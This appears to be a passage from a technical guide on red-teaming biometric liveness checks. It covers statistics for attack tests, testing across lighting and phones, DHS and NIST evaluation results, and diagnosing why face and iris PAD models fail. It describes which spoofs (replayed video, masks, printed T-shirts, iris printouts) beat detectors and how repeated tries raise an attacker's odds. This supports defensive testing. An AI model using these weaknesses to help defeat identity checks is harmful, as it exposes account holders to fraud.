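1. Draw 15 people at random from the 15 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. For each person drawn, draw ten of their results at random, again allowing repeats.
3. Calculate the success rate in this new set of 150 results.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and find the rate that 95% of the sets don't exceed.

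This upper bound is about 11% for the first product. It is 20% for the second because some of the randomly drawn sets include the vulnerable person three times. If no attempts succeeded, every set would have a rate of 0%, so the bootstrap could not give a useful upper bound.

A quicker way to allow for clustering is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of tries per person, and r measures how similar the results are for one person. If r is 0, two tries on the same person are no more alike than tries on different people. If r is 1, every try on the same person ends the same way. Dividing the total number of tries by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent tries that would give the same information.

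If each person makes ten tries and the correlation between tries by the same person (r) is assumed to be 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 150 tries give about as much information as 41 independent ones. If none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 7% instead of 2%. If ten succeed, the 95% interval widens from 4–12% to about 2–19%.

The value of 0.3 for r is only an assumption, and a test with no successes can't improve on it because all the results are the same. The team has to take r from an earlier test or try several values. In the Red Bleed test where one volunteer accounted for all ten failures, the usual estimate of r is about 0.47, which would make the 440 attempts equivalent to only about 44 independent ones. An estimate that depends on one volunteer is unreliable, but it suggests that 0.3 isn't too pessimistic.

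In one calculation, the FIDO Alliance cautiously counts only one comparison per person, although each person makes ten. If a test of 25 genuine users produces no false rejections, FIDO therefore puts the upper bound on the false rejection rate at 1.61/25, or 6.4%. The same calculation for an attack test on 15 people gives 1.61/15, or about 11%. By that reasoning, even if all 150 attacks in such a test failed, the result wouldn't show that the true success rate is below 7%.

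The next table shows how the choice between more people and more tries affects the result when r is 0.3.

| People | Tries each | Total tries | Equivalent independent tries | Upper bound if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 41 | 7.1% |
| 15 | 20 | 300 | 45 | 6.5% |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 68 | 4.3% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 94 | 3.1% |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 150 | 2.0% |

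Doubling the tries on the same 15 people hardly helps. However many tries the team makes on them, the results are never worth more than 15/0.3 = 50 independent tries. Spreading the same 150 tries over 30 people helps much more, but it requires twice as many instruments.

Suppose the invented bank wants 95% confidence that replayed video gets into its app on fewer than 5% of tries. If none succeeds, 59 independent tries are enough. If r is 0.3, the team could test 59 people once each, 32 people three times each or 22 people ten times each. Video is cheap to record, so 32 people is probably sensible. Custom masks cost more per person, so the team might prefer 22 people for those.

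If one try succeeds, the number of independent tries required rises from 59 to 93. The team should decide in advance whether to extend the test in that case. If it keeps adding tries until the result looks good enough, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

The pass mark can also take clustering into account. CEN defines one limit for the number of successful attacks against one person and another for the number of people who reach that limit, and leaves the values to each application's profile. Under such a rule, the second invented product could fail while the first passed.

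### Why each species needs its own result

The 4% limit on all species together would miss some serious weaknesses on its own. If a system accepts one species on 60 of 150 tries and never accepts the other 13, its pooled rate is 60/2,100, or 2.9%. It would pass the pooled limit and fail only the limit for each species, although an attacker with the right fake would get in on 40% of tries.

The pooled limit can fail a system that passes the separate test for every species. A system that accepted ten attempts from each of the 14 species would pass each test, but its pooled rate would be 6.7%, above the 4% limit. To meet that limit, it must average no more than six accepted attempts per species.

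Testing many species also makes a system more likely to fail by bad luck. The table shows the probability of at most 10 successes in 150 tries, assuming that tries are independent and the true success rate is the same for every species.

| True rate | Chance of passing one species | Chance of passing all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 92% |
| 4% | 96% | 57% |
| 5% | 87% | 14% |
| 7% | 52% | 0.01% |

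A system with a true rate of 5% in every test is within the 7% limit, but it has only a 14% chance of passing all 14 tests. For remote face checks, it would also have to meet the pooled limit, which it would do only about 2% of the time. A vendor therefore has to aim well below 7%. A system with a true rate of 3% would probably pass.

In practice, the chance of passing all 14 tests will probably differ somewhat. The same 15 people supply the faces for every species, so if that group happens to be easy for the system, all the tests become easier. Clustering within a species also makes that species' result less predictable, which makes a good system more likely to fail and a bad one more likely to pass.

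The highest rate among 14 species is partly luck too. If the true rate is 5% for every species, the highest observed rate will typically be about 8%, or 12 successes in 150. One reason ISO/IEC gives for using the highest rate anyway is that attackers may use fakes that nobody tested. That is a good reason to act on the highest rate, but it doesn't make the rate accurate. Testers need a new count to get an accurate rate for the most successful species, just as they do after a search.

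### Android's 385 attempts

Android recommends a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence and gives 385 as the number of tries required. The usual formula for the number of tries is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the expected success rate and d is the margin. With d = 0.05, the formula gives 385 only if p is 50%, the value that requires the most tries. That is a safe assumption when the tester has no idea what the rate will be. But Android's stated range for the true rate with this margin, 2% to 12%, implies an observed rate of 7%. At that rate, about 100 independent tries give the same margin, and 385 tries reduce it to about 2.5 points.

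The 385 tries are "per subject", according to the table's column heading, and the time estimate of 32.1 hours is for ten people at 30 seconds per try. That makes 3,850 tries for one species. If they were all independent, the margin of error at 7% would be less than one percentage point.

The 3,850 tries wouldn't be independent, because they cover only ten people. If the correlation between tries on the same person (r) is 0.3, the design effect for 385 tries per person is about 116, so the 3,850 tries are equivalent to about 33 independent ones. The minimum in Android's protocol, ten tries on each of ten people, takes 50 minutes and is equivalent to about 27. The other 31 hours needed for 3,850 tries add very little information. The 150 tries in the FIDO Alliance's design provide more information than the 3,850 because they cover 15 people.

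Laboratories may not follow this table literally. Bhattacharjee says non-disclosure agreements prevent his laboratory from discussing its Android certification tests in detail, and Android asks manufacturers to contact it for the latest guidance. A red team that plans from the public page should treat 385 as a total and spread it over as many people as it can recruit.

### Five tries in a row

The FIDO Alliance limits remote face checks to five transactions. If each has a 7% chance of success and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

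1 − (1 − 0.07)⁵ = 0.30

Repeated tries turn a success rate that sounds low into a 30% chance of getting in. At the 15% limit, an attacker with five tries has a 56% chance.

Clustering reduces these figures for an average victim. If the fake always works on 7% of people and never on anybody else, the chance of success stays at 7% even after five tries. With r at 0.3, a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) gives about 20%. But the chance can differ greatly between people. If a fake works half the time on a particular person, five tries against that person's phone have a 97% chance of at least one success.

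The attacker may also learn from each try, in which case the tries are not independent. A message such as "move closer" may help the attacker place the fake better next time. In an invented example, the chance of success starts at 7% and rises by three points after each failure, reaching 19% on the fifth try. The chance of at least one success in five tries is then about 50%. A test that doesn't let the operator learn between tries would miss this, so the red team should also run some complete sequences of five in which the operator adjusts the fake after each failure. It should record these separately from the tries with constant settings.

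Even the single-try rate matters when a fraud group has many targets. A group that attacks 1,000 accounts once each, with a 7% success rate, can expect to get into about 70, however much the results cluster by person. Five tries per account would raise that to about 200 with r at 0.3, or about 300 if the tries were independent. A stricter limit on tries per account would reduce the extra successes but not the first 70.

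## Testing in poor light, on different devices and with different people

A success rate measured on one phone in a bright office applies only to those conditions. Customers of the invented banking app may open accounts in bed at night, on old phones, with nobody to tell them where to look. An attacker can choose whichever of these conditions best suit the fake.

In a stress test, the team repeats the attacks and the genuine presentations while varying the light, the device, the capture procedure and the people. The software version and the operating point stay the same throughout. If the developers changed the threshold between tests in a bright room and a dark one, nobody could tell whether the light or the threshold had changed the results. For voice systems, the team would vary background noise instead of light, and for fingerprint readers, skin dryness.

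The team should summarise attack results and genuine users' results differently. Suppose the invented app has a BPCER of 1% in good light and 12% in poor light, and a fifth of genuine sign-ins happen in poor light. The weighted average, 3.2%, is a fair estimate of how often the app rejects genuine customers. For attacks, the team should report the result from the worst condition, just as it reports the most successful species. It should also repeat a short search in each condition, because the attack angle that works best in office light may not work best in the dark.

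The attacker's control over lighting and device depends on the product. A phone thief can switch off the lights but has to use the victim's phone, while someone opening an account remotely can choose both the lighting and the phone.

### Nine systems in the dark

Howard and colleagues tested how well commercial passive PAD recognises genuine users in different conditions. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers photographed themselves with an Apple iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. All used an app that took the picture automatically once it found a centred face of the right size. About half also took pictures guided by a member of staff, in office light (600 to 650 lux) and in low light (0 to 20 lux, from darkness to a dimly lit room).

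The researchers ran the images through nine PAD systems, each from a different vendor. The vendors had configured the systems beforehand to aim for a BPCER of 1%. A non-response counted as an error. The benchmark was a BPCER below 3% on all three phones, so the table gives each system's result on the phone where it performed worst.

| System | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
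| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Met the benchmark | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Only system G met the benchmark in all three scenarios. That result is somewhat uncertain because, with about 300 people per phone, an observed rate of 2% has a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 4%.

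A buyer who tested only in office light would have had no reason to prefer system G to system C. In low light, C rejected 66% of genuine users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. Howard and colleagues estimate that, across all the systems, error rates varied almost as much between phones as between vendors.

They also estimate that low light multiplies the odds of an error by about four, and automatic capture by about two. Odds are the ratio of errors to non-errors, so multiplying the odds by four doesn't always multiply the error rate by four. For a typical system with a BPCER of 1.4% in office light, the model predicts 5.4% in low light, which is close to four times as high. But for a system with a BPCER of 20%, the odds would rise from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1, which is a BPCER of 50%, only two and a half times as high. The estimates are averages across systems, and on the phone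 where B performed worst, it did better in low light than in office light.

The effect of automatic capture is less certain than the effect of low light. The light was warmer and came more from the front in the automatic capture scenario than in the staff-guided office sessions, so the capture procedure may not explain the whole difference. The study also didn't test automatic capture in low light, although customers would use the bank's app that way at night.

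Howard and colleagues measured only false rejections and presented no attacks, so their results don't show whether fakes work better in the dark. A system that starts rejecting genuine users in poor light might reject more fakes too, or it might lose the cue it used to tell them apart. The team has to measure APCER in each condition to find out, and can't assume that conditions are interchangeable. *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture* (2026) measures APCER after a move from a constrained "Car" setting to a more variable "Moving" one, and warns that results in one direction may not hold in the other.

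### When a looser threshold lets old attacks back in

False rejections in the dark still matter for security because they give the developer a reason to loosen PAD. Nearly all users are genuine, so complaints about rejections will be far more common than reports of spoofing. Howard and colleagues warn that system owners may feel pressure to reconfigure a fragile system to accommodate genuine users, and that doing so can weaken attack detection even in good conditions.

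In a hypothetical example, presentation attack detection (PAD) gives each presentation a score and rejects any that score above 50. The red team has made 150 attempts with replayed video in office light. After complaints about sign-in at night, the developer raises the limit to 60.

| PAD rejects scores above | BPCER, office light | BPCER, low light | Replayed videos that PAD accepts, office light |
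|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 12% | 3 of 150 (2%) |
| 60 | 0.2% | 3% | 30 of 150 (20%) |

The change solves the problem customers noticed. But PAD now accepts 27 videos that the red team had logged as rejected because they scored between 50 and 60. It accepts them even in office light, where genuine users had hardly any trouble, because the same limit applies everywhere. The red team's report still gives the figure as 2%, with nothing to show readers that this no longer applies.

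If the team logged the scores, it can recount the old attempts against the new limit in a few minutes. The recount gives a useful early warning, but the team still has to run the attacks again and repeat some of the original search. During that search, the testers may have abandoned a mask that never scored below 65 because the old limit of 50 seemed unreachable. With the limit at 60, a little more work on that mask might be enough to get it accepted.

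If the bank loosened the PAD threshold only in the dark, the results from office light would still hold, but an attacker can turn off the light. The team would then have to test the attacks in the dark at the looser threshold. The bank could instead keep the threshold unchanged and ask the customer to find better light or use a PIN. Some customers will find that annoying, and the bank has to decide whether their annoyance matters more than the extra risk from a looser threshold.

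The developer can estimate the downside of a change before making it. NIST (2023) published a comparison of passive PAD software that reported results at two thresholds for each type of attack, giving the APCER when BPCER was 1% and the BPCER when APCER was 1%. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, the comparison covered 82 algorithms and nine types of attack. A red team with access to the scores could calculate the same two figures for each phone and light level.

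### The Homeland Security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security has sponsored two larger comparisons that included attacks at the Maryland Test Facility, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) and the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). The facility anonymised the vendors, but some later identified themselves, mostly to announce good results. The facility's published tables are therefore a better guide to the whole field than the vendors' announcements.

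Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* describes how RIVTD worked. Testers ran the passive systems on images and video they had already collected, while volunteers used the active systems in person. A total of 661 volunteers took part. The benchmark for both BPCER and APCER was below 3%, and a non-response counted as an error for a genuine user but not for an attack. There were more than 1,200 attacks, which fell into Classes A, B and C.

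According to the vendor Paravision (2026), RIVR's Class A covered printouts and screen replays, Class B masks and cut-out photographs, and Class C attacks that needed specialised hardware or cost more. These classes resemble the FIDO Alliance's levels, but the Alliance puts replayed video at Level B. RIVR had 645 volunteers and used the same three phone models as Howard and colleagues.

The table combines the RIVTD results with those in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

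| | RIVTD | RIVR |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 6 active, 15 passive | 6 active, 12 passive |
| BPCER limit | 3% | 5% |
| Met the BPCER limit | 0 active, 9 passive | 2 active, 8 passive |
| Met the APCER limit | 2 active, 2 passive | 3 active, 1 passive |

In both tests, most passive systems were acceptable to genuine users, but very few stopped enough attacks. The two columns don't show a trend, because the two tests used different limits and systems.

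Hardly any system met both the APCER and BPCER benchmarks. According to *IDLive Face*, a page by the vendor ID R&D, four of the 21 RIVTD systems met the APCER benchmark, but the lowest BPCER among those four was 8.5%, so none also met the 3% BPCER benchmark. In RIVR, two of the 18 systems met every threshold. Paravision's passive system had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER of about 0.5%, and an active system from Idemia had an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%. By Paravision's account, the next-best passive system had eight times the APCER of Paravision's, which would be about 14%.

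Results also varied widely between systems. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that one system accepted 88% of screen and print attacks, while the median was 2%. Among the active systems, the share of genuine users who got through ranged from 41% to 94%.

Incode, a vendor that took part in RIVR, explains that the published APCER is the rate for the single most successful type of attack in the worst class, so a system that stopped every fake except one kind could fail. Incode has an interest in making this point, because it missed the threshold despite having the second-lowest passive APCER. The rule is still sensible, for the same reason that ISO/IEC prefers the rate of the most successful species. But the failure of 11 of 12 passive systems doesn't mean that 11 of 12 accept most fakes.

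A system that stops expensive fakes may still accept cheap ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system blocked every Class C attack but failed to meet the APCER threshold, so it must have accepted too many of the cheaper Class A or B attacks.

Whether a system passed could also depend on the phone. In RIVR, an active system from Identy.io accepted no attacks. According to the company's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), its BPCER was 3.4% on Android but about 6% on iOS, so it met the 5% limit only on Android. ID R&D's RIVTD entry met the usability benchmark on several devices, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, so its 8.5% presumably came from another device.

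Conformance tests can be much narrower. iBeta's *Microsoft PAD Retest Confirmation Letter* (2025) describes a test of Microsoft's face liveness service on one phone, an iPhone 14 Pro Max running iOS 18.2. A bank whose customers own hundreds of phone models would need to test the service on some of the others.

### Older users and other groups

The clearest difference between groups in RIVTD was by age. Active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 or over. BPCER was significantly higher for older users in ten of the 12 combinations of active system and phone that the laboratory analysed. The laboratory found no consistent difference by gender, race or skin tone.

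Among the 15 passive systems, only one or two showed a significant difference for any given characteristic, which is close to what chance alone would produce. If the laboratory used the usual 5% significance level and no system treated the groups differently, there would be a 54% chance of at least one significant result among 15 systems. Significant differences in ten of the 12 active systems are very unlikely to be chance, even though the results are not fully independent because the same volunteers used all the active systems.

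The contrast suggests that many older users failed because they had trouble with the interaction, not because PAD misjudged their faces. Nobody appears to have tested that explanation directly, and passive systems differ from active ones in other ways. A developer could check it by watching where older users fail. If the instructions are confusing or the time limit is too short, fixing them would help older customers without loosening the threshold for everybody.

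Digital Government Hub's *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* summarises a test of five commercial products. Two treated demographic groups equitably, and two performed worse for certain groups. The test covered complete identity checks, including document checks and face matching, so PAD may not have caused the differences.

A small test can't reliably show whether a new product performs differently for different groups of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 9% and 20%, a team needs about 160 people in each group, with one presentation each. To detect a difference between 2% and 4%, it needs more than 1,100 in each group. A red team can't make masks of that many people, although a bank could collect that many genuine presentations in a public trial.

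For attacks, the relevant group is the people whose faces are copied, because they are the customers whose accounts are at risk. If the team copies 15 faces, five from each of three age groups, one person who is easy to impersonate makes up a fifth of a group. If PAD accepts every mask of one 70-year-old, the team can report that result, and it is worth testing masks of other people that age, but the team can't yet conclude that PAD protects older people less well.

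### Fitting the test into the time available

The FIDO Alliance's test design requires 2,100 transactions on one phone at one light level. Repeating it on three phones at three light levels makes nine conditions and 18,900 transactions. At 30 seconds each, these take about 158 hours, or nearly four working weeks for one test station. Testing three capture procedures in each condition would triple that time.

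Screening is one way to save time. The invented bank's team could run the full 2,100 transactions in one condition, then present each of its 210 instruments once in each of the other eight, adding 1,680 transactions. This would screen 112 combinations of species and new condition, and the team would then run a full 150 transactions on each combination that produced a success. If ten did, the total would be 5,280 transactions, or 44 hours.

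Screening can miss moderate weaknesses, because each combination gets only 15 tries. If a fake works on 20% of tries, there is about a 4% chance that all 15 will fail. If it works on 10%, which would still exceed the Alliance's 7% limit, the chance is 21%. A species that fails in office light may also work in the dark, so that failure isn't a reason to drop it from the screen.

Varying one thing at a time takes even fewer tests, but it can miss a large problem. Suppose a tester had started with system C from Howard and colleagues' study, on the Samsung in office light. Dimming the light would have raised BPCER from 0% to 4%, and changing only the phone would have left it at 0%. The tester would have missed the 66% BPCER on the iPhone in low light because that test changes both the phone and the light.

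A pairwise design avoids that particular mistake by including every pair of settings at least once, without testing every full combination. The design below covers three phones, three kinds of light, three capture procedures and three age groups in nine conditions instead of 81.

| Condition | Phone | Light | Capture | Age of the person copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone 1 | Office | Automatic photo | 18–45 |
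| 2 | Phone 1 | Low | Manual photo | 46–65 |
| 3 | Phone 1 | Backlit | Video | Over 65 |
| 4 | Phone 2 | Office | Manual photo | Over 65 |
| 5 | Phone 2 | Low | Video | 18–45 |
| 6 | Phone 2 | Backlit | Automatic photo | 46–65 |
| 7 | Phone 3 | Office | Video | 46–65 |
| 8 | Phone 3 | Low | Automatic photo | Over 65 |
| 9 | Phone 3 | Backlit | Manual photo | 18–45 |

Testing all 81 combinations in full would take 170,100 transactions, or about 1,420 hours. These nine take 18,900, the same number as testing only three phones at three light levels. If the team presents each instrument only once in each condition, the nine combinations take 1,890 transactions, or about 16 hours. But the design needs 15 people in each age group, so the team has to recruit 45 people and make 630 instruments.

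To find the cause of a high attack success rate in one condition, the team has to start from that condition and change one setting at a time. If masks often succeed in condition 6, for example, the cause could be the phone, the backlight, the automatic capture, the age group or some combination of them.

Pairwise designs can also miss weaknesses that appear only when three particular settings are combined. The table includes nine of the 27 possible combinations of phone, light level and capture procedure. If a fake works only on phone 1, in low light, with automatic capture, the team won't find it, because the only low-light test on phone 1 uses a manual photo. The team can reduce this risk by adding a few combinations it has particular reason to worry about. For the bank, a good addition would be automatic capture in low light on its customers' most common phone.

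## What successful attacks show about the model

If testers repeatedly use masks to get into the hypothetical bank's app on one phone in one kind of light, the team knows the conditions in which the app fails but not the cause. The developers need to know the cause, because a fix to the wrong part of the system may stop the tested masks but few other attacks.

### Finding the part that failed

For every successful attack, the team should save the camera image, the part PAD analysed, the PAD score, the match score and the final decision. Suppose the app's PAD rejects scores above 50 and its matcher accepts scores of 80 or more. The app accepted all three of these hypothetical attacks.

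| Attack | PAD score | Match score | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed video of the owner | 41 | 93 | PAD |
| Mask of a stranger | 44 | 84 | PAD and the matcher |
| Printed photograph of the owner | 63 | 97 | The rule combining them |

The matcher correctly matched the video, which showed the owner, but it wrongly matched the stranger's mask. PAD detected the printed photograph, but the app still accepted it, and the team found a rule that ignores PAD whenever the match score is above 95. A developer probably added the rule to help genuine users whom PAD had wrongly rejected, but a good copy of the owner also gets a near-perfect match score. Retraining PAD would not have stopped this attack.

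Sometimes the fault is in the input to PAD. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) studied T-shirts printed with a face, which border authorities had already identified as a possible means of impersonation. Eight volunteers wore 100 different shirts for a total of 1,608 attacks, with each shirt worn by at least two people in eight poses. Three face detectors found the printed face in more than 99% of images. When the wearers covered their own faces, the detectors rarely found the real one. Two face recognition systems then accepted about 99% of the attacks.

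The best of five existing PAD methods had a detection equal error rate (D-EER) of about 12.5% on these shirts. D-EER is the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal. Such methods normally analyse only the face region, and cropping to it removes the most obvious clue, that the face is on somebody's chest. Ibsen and colleagues instead used the whole image and compared the height of the face with the height of the person. This separated every attack from all 152 genuine presentations.

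The perfect score is less certain than it sounds. The genuine presentations came from only 19 people, each alone in front of a plain white wall, and the researchers chose the best threshold using the same data. If each person counts as one observation, zero errors among 19 people is compatible with a BPCER of up to about 15%. The check also works only if the wearer's body is in view, which it may not be in a selfie, and it wouldn't catch a picture held in front of the face. The diagnosis is still convincing, because a wider view of the scene solved a problem that five methods had not.

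### Finding the cue

Once the team knows that PAD misclassified the video, it can look for the cue that PAD relied on by repeating the attack with one property changed and comparing the scores.

In this invented case, the team had made all its earlier attacks in a laboratory with a grey curtain, where presentation attack detection (PAD) rejected replayed videos. Then a tester replayed a video in a kitchen and got in. The team made ten presentations of each kind, and scores for the same set-up had a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a difference of less than about 3.5 points between two averages could easily be due to chance.

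| Presentation | Average PAD score |
|---|---|
| Replayed video in the kitchen (the successful attack) | 41 |
| The same, with a dimmer screen | 43 |
| The same, on another model of screen | 40 |
| Printed photograph in the kitchen | 44 |
| Replayed video in front of the laboratory curtain | 72 |
| Owner's own face in the kitchen | 18 |
| Owner's own face in front of the laboratory curtain | 47 |

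Only the curtain made a clear difference to the attack. The owner's real face, used as a control, also scored 29 points higher in front of the curtain, so presentation attack detection (PAD) was reacting to the curtain. The fake added only 23 to 25 points, which wasn't enough to reach the limit in a kitchen.

The attacks in PAD's training data probably came from a room with a similar curtain, while the genuine faces came from people's homes. The developers can check this by looking at the images. Lowering the limit from 50 to 30 would stop the video in the kitchen, but it would also lock out an owner standing in front of a grey curtain. The team also has to repeat its laboratory tests somewhere else, because the curtain made PAD look better than it was.

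Changing one property at a time can miss a cue if PAD can use another in its place. If no single change affects the score, the team should try changes in pairs, as it did when searching for attacks. With passive PAD, the team can also edit the background of saved images and score them in bulk. Editing leaves traces that may affect the score, so the team should confirm the result with a few presentations to the sensor.

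Real networks do learn irrelevant cues. In *RoPAD*, Jaiswal, Xia and colleagues (2019) list a person's identity, pose and background among the things that shouldn't affect PAD but can. They trained one network normally and a second with a method that separates such information from what the network needs for its decision. On images from a US government test, the normal network accepted 28.7% of attacks. The average of APCER and BPCER was 14.6% for the normal network and about 2.5% for the second. The test set had only 94 attack images, four of them showing silicone masks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

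### What saliency maps add

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected a model's score. In the kitchen example, if the map had been brightest around the edges of the picture, the team would have known to test the background first and would not have had to change the screen.

The map wouldn't have shown whether the curtain's colour, folds or evenness mattered, or whether a different background would change the decision. The team would have to change the background to learn the latter. Different mapping methods can highlight different regions of the same image, so a map is better treated as a source of hypotheses.

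A sensible-looking map is also weak evidence that PAD will recognise new attacks. The developers of D-NetPAD, an iris PAD network, had used such maps to argue that its decisions were interpretable. Boyd, Speth and colleagues (2022) tested the network in *State Of The Art In Open-Set Iris Presentation Attack Detection* and found that it accepted 75% of paper printouts when its training data contained none.

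### Leaving one species out

Boyd and colleagues found that weakness by testing each detector on a kind of attack it had never seen. A developer can do the same with leave-one-species-out testing:

1. Sort all the attack data by species.
2. Remove one species from the training and validation data, along with any close relatives.
3. Train a new PAD model on the remaining species and on genuine presentations.
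4. Choose the threshold on the validation data and then leave it alone.
5. Test the model on the missing species and on genuine users who weren't in the training data, and report APCER and BPCER.
6. Put the species back, remove the next one and start again with a new model.

With 14 species, this means training 14 models. The company will release a different model, trained on all 14 species. The test therefore shows how well the developers' training method prepares a model for an unfamiliar species, and suggests how the released model might handle a fake that nobody has thought of yet.

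Fixing the threshold in advance matters because developers can't adjust it to a new fake before an attacker uses it. *Compact Vision Models for Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) chooses a threshold on validation data and applies it unchanged to known and unknown attacks. D-EER instead uses a threshold calculated from the test results. It is useful for comparing models but tends to overstate how well they would perform in use.

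### Seven kinds of iris attack in 2022

Boyd and colleagues assembled 458,790 iris images, the largest public collection of its kind at the time. The attacks fell into seven types: artificial eyes, textured contact lenses, paper printouts, printouts of eyes with textured lenses, synthetic images, diseased eyes and eyes photographed after death. Whenever the researchers held out ordinary printouts from training, they also held out printouts of eyes with textured lenses, because otherwise the detectors would still have been trained on printed paper.

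They tested five open-source detectors and several ensembles that combined three of them. The table gives some of the results for printouts.

| Detector | APCER for all seven types, with all in training | APCER for printouts, with printouts left out | BPCER, with printouts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegionalPAD | 33% | 10% | 98% |
| DACNN | 5% | 66% | 0.6% |
| D-NetPAD | 0.2% | 75% | 0.9% |
| OSIPAD | 0.9% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
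| VAEPAD | 3% | 81% | 0.9% |
| Sigmoid ensemble | 5% | 20% | 10% |

Most of the detectors accepted the majority of printouts. RegionalPAD stopped 90% of them, but only because it rejected almost every genuine eye as well. The sigmoid ensemble did best overall, but it had been one of the weaker systems when all the attack types were in the training data, so a developer who chose a detector by its results on familiar attacks would have picked a different one.

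The acceptance rate also depended on the threshold. D-NetPAD accepted 75% of printouts at its developers' original threshold, and 97.5% when Boyd and colleagues used a threshold that gave 0.2% false alarms on their validation data.

No detector classified more than 28% of images correctly when textured lenses were the missing type. That figure depends on the mix of images, because the test had 27,372 lens images and 5,331 genuine ones. A detector that called every image genuine would score 16.3%, and several scored almost exactly that. Two of the seven types aren't ordinary presentation attacks, since diseased eyes involve no intent to deceive and the synthetic images never passed through a sensor. Even without those two, the study shows severe failures on prints and lenses, which are among the oldest ways to attack an iris scanner.

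### What newer work finds

Larger networks haven't solved the problem for irises. In *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested five foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images. When textured lenses were left out of the training data, D-EER was typically close to 50%, no better than chance. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) also reports that such models do well on some unseen iris attacks and poorly on others.

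The results for faces are better. In *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) left out each of 14 attack types in turn. The average of APCER and BPCER was 3.36% across all the types. It was 0.19% for seven of them, including silicone masks and prints, but 9.22% for replayed video and 12.49% for attacks intended to obscure the wearer's identity. An older detector in the same comparison had an error of 1.3% on the identity-obscuring attacks but 17.9% on replayed video.

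Part of the difference between faces and irises may come from how researchers divide the attacks into types. The face collection has several kinds of mask, so a model trained without silicone masks has still been trained on other kinds. A developer who wants a harder test can leave all masks out of the training data.

For unknown attacks, as for known ones, the worst result matters more than the average. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020) evaluated each detector only on the attack species, left out of training, that it handled worst. The paper's own method had an equal error rate of 27.8%, and only one earlier detector did better than chance.

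Testing a model on a new kind of attack instrument is more realistic than testing it on an old kind that researchers have removed from the training data. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) bought 28 stretchable masks, each printed with a person's face, from an online seller. They used an iPhone 11 Pro to film 25 people and three mannequins wearing the masks on the front or the back of the head. They compared the resulting 51,218 attack images with 3,760 images of 100 genuine users.

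The researchers tested five published PAD methods that had not been trained on nylon masks. They ran four versions of each method, trained on different combinations of public datasets. The table gives the average D-EER for masks worn by people.

| Method | Front of the head | Back of the head |
|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.95% | 6.28% |
| DGUA | 3.39% | 4.43% |
| FLIP | 9.07% | 5.89% |
| LMFD | 12.57% | 9.19% |
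| GACD | 17.41% | 28.40% |

Some methods can therefore cope with an unfamiliar attack instrument, but a buyer couldn't have known beforehand which ones would. GACD's results for masks on the front of the head had a standard deviation of 21 points, so the same method could be good or useless depending on its training data.

There is less evidence than the number of images suggests, because five images came from each short video and all the attacks used the same 28 masks. All the genuine users were Asian, while the masks also showed white and African faces, so some of the difference in scores may come from the ethnicity of the faces and not the nylon. Manasa and colleagues also didn't report whether a matcher would accept the masks, so their results don't measure how many accounts the masks would open.

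### Odin

Odin, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, aimed to detect unknown attacks on face, fingerprint and iris recognition. According to IARPA's *Odin*, one component, Thor, would develop PAD, and another, Loki, would attack it as a red team. Identity Week's *IARPA seeks info on biometric attack detection tech* reports that a team could join only one of the two. Thor's developers would work on known attacks first, then unknown ones, and finally on reaching error rates suitable for real use.

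ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, announced in 2017 that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and NIST would test Thor's systems independently. Biometric Update's *Substantial improvements to biometric spoof attack detection possible in short term* reports that the November 2019 test involved 699 people, 977 instruments and 244,789 trials, as well as make-up artists trained specifically to challenge the systems. All the attacks came from published sources such as journals, hacker sites and YouTube, so "unknown" meant only that an attack was new to the system.

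Odin's final target was to detect 97% of attacks on average with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. In PAD testing terms, that is an average APCER of 3% at a BPCER of 0.2%. The false alarm target is very strict: in a test of 699 people, 0.2% is between one and two people, so a single user with an unusual face could determine whether a system met it. The detection target is an average, so a system could miss every attack from one of 34 equally weighted species and still meet it.

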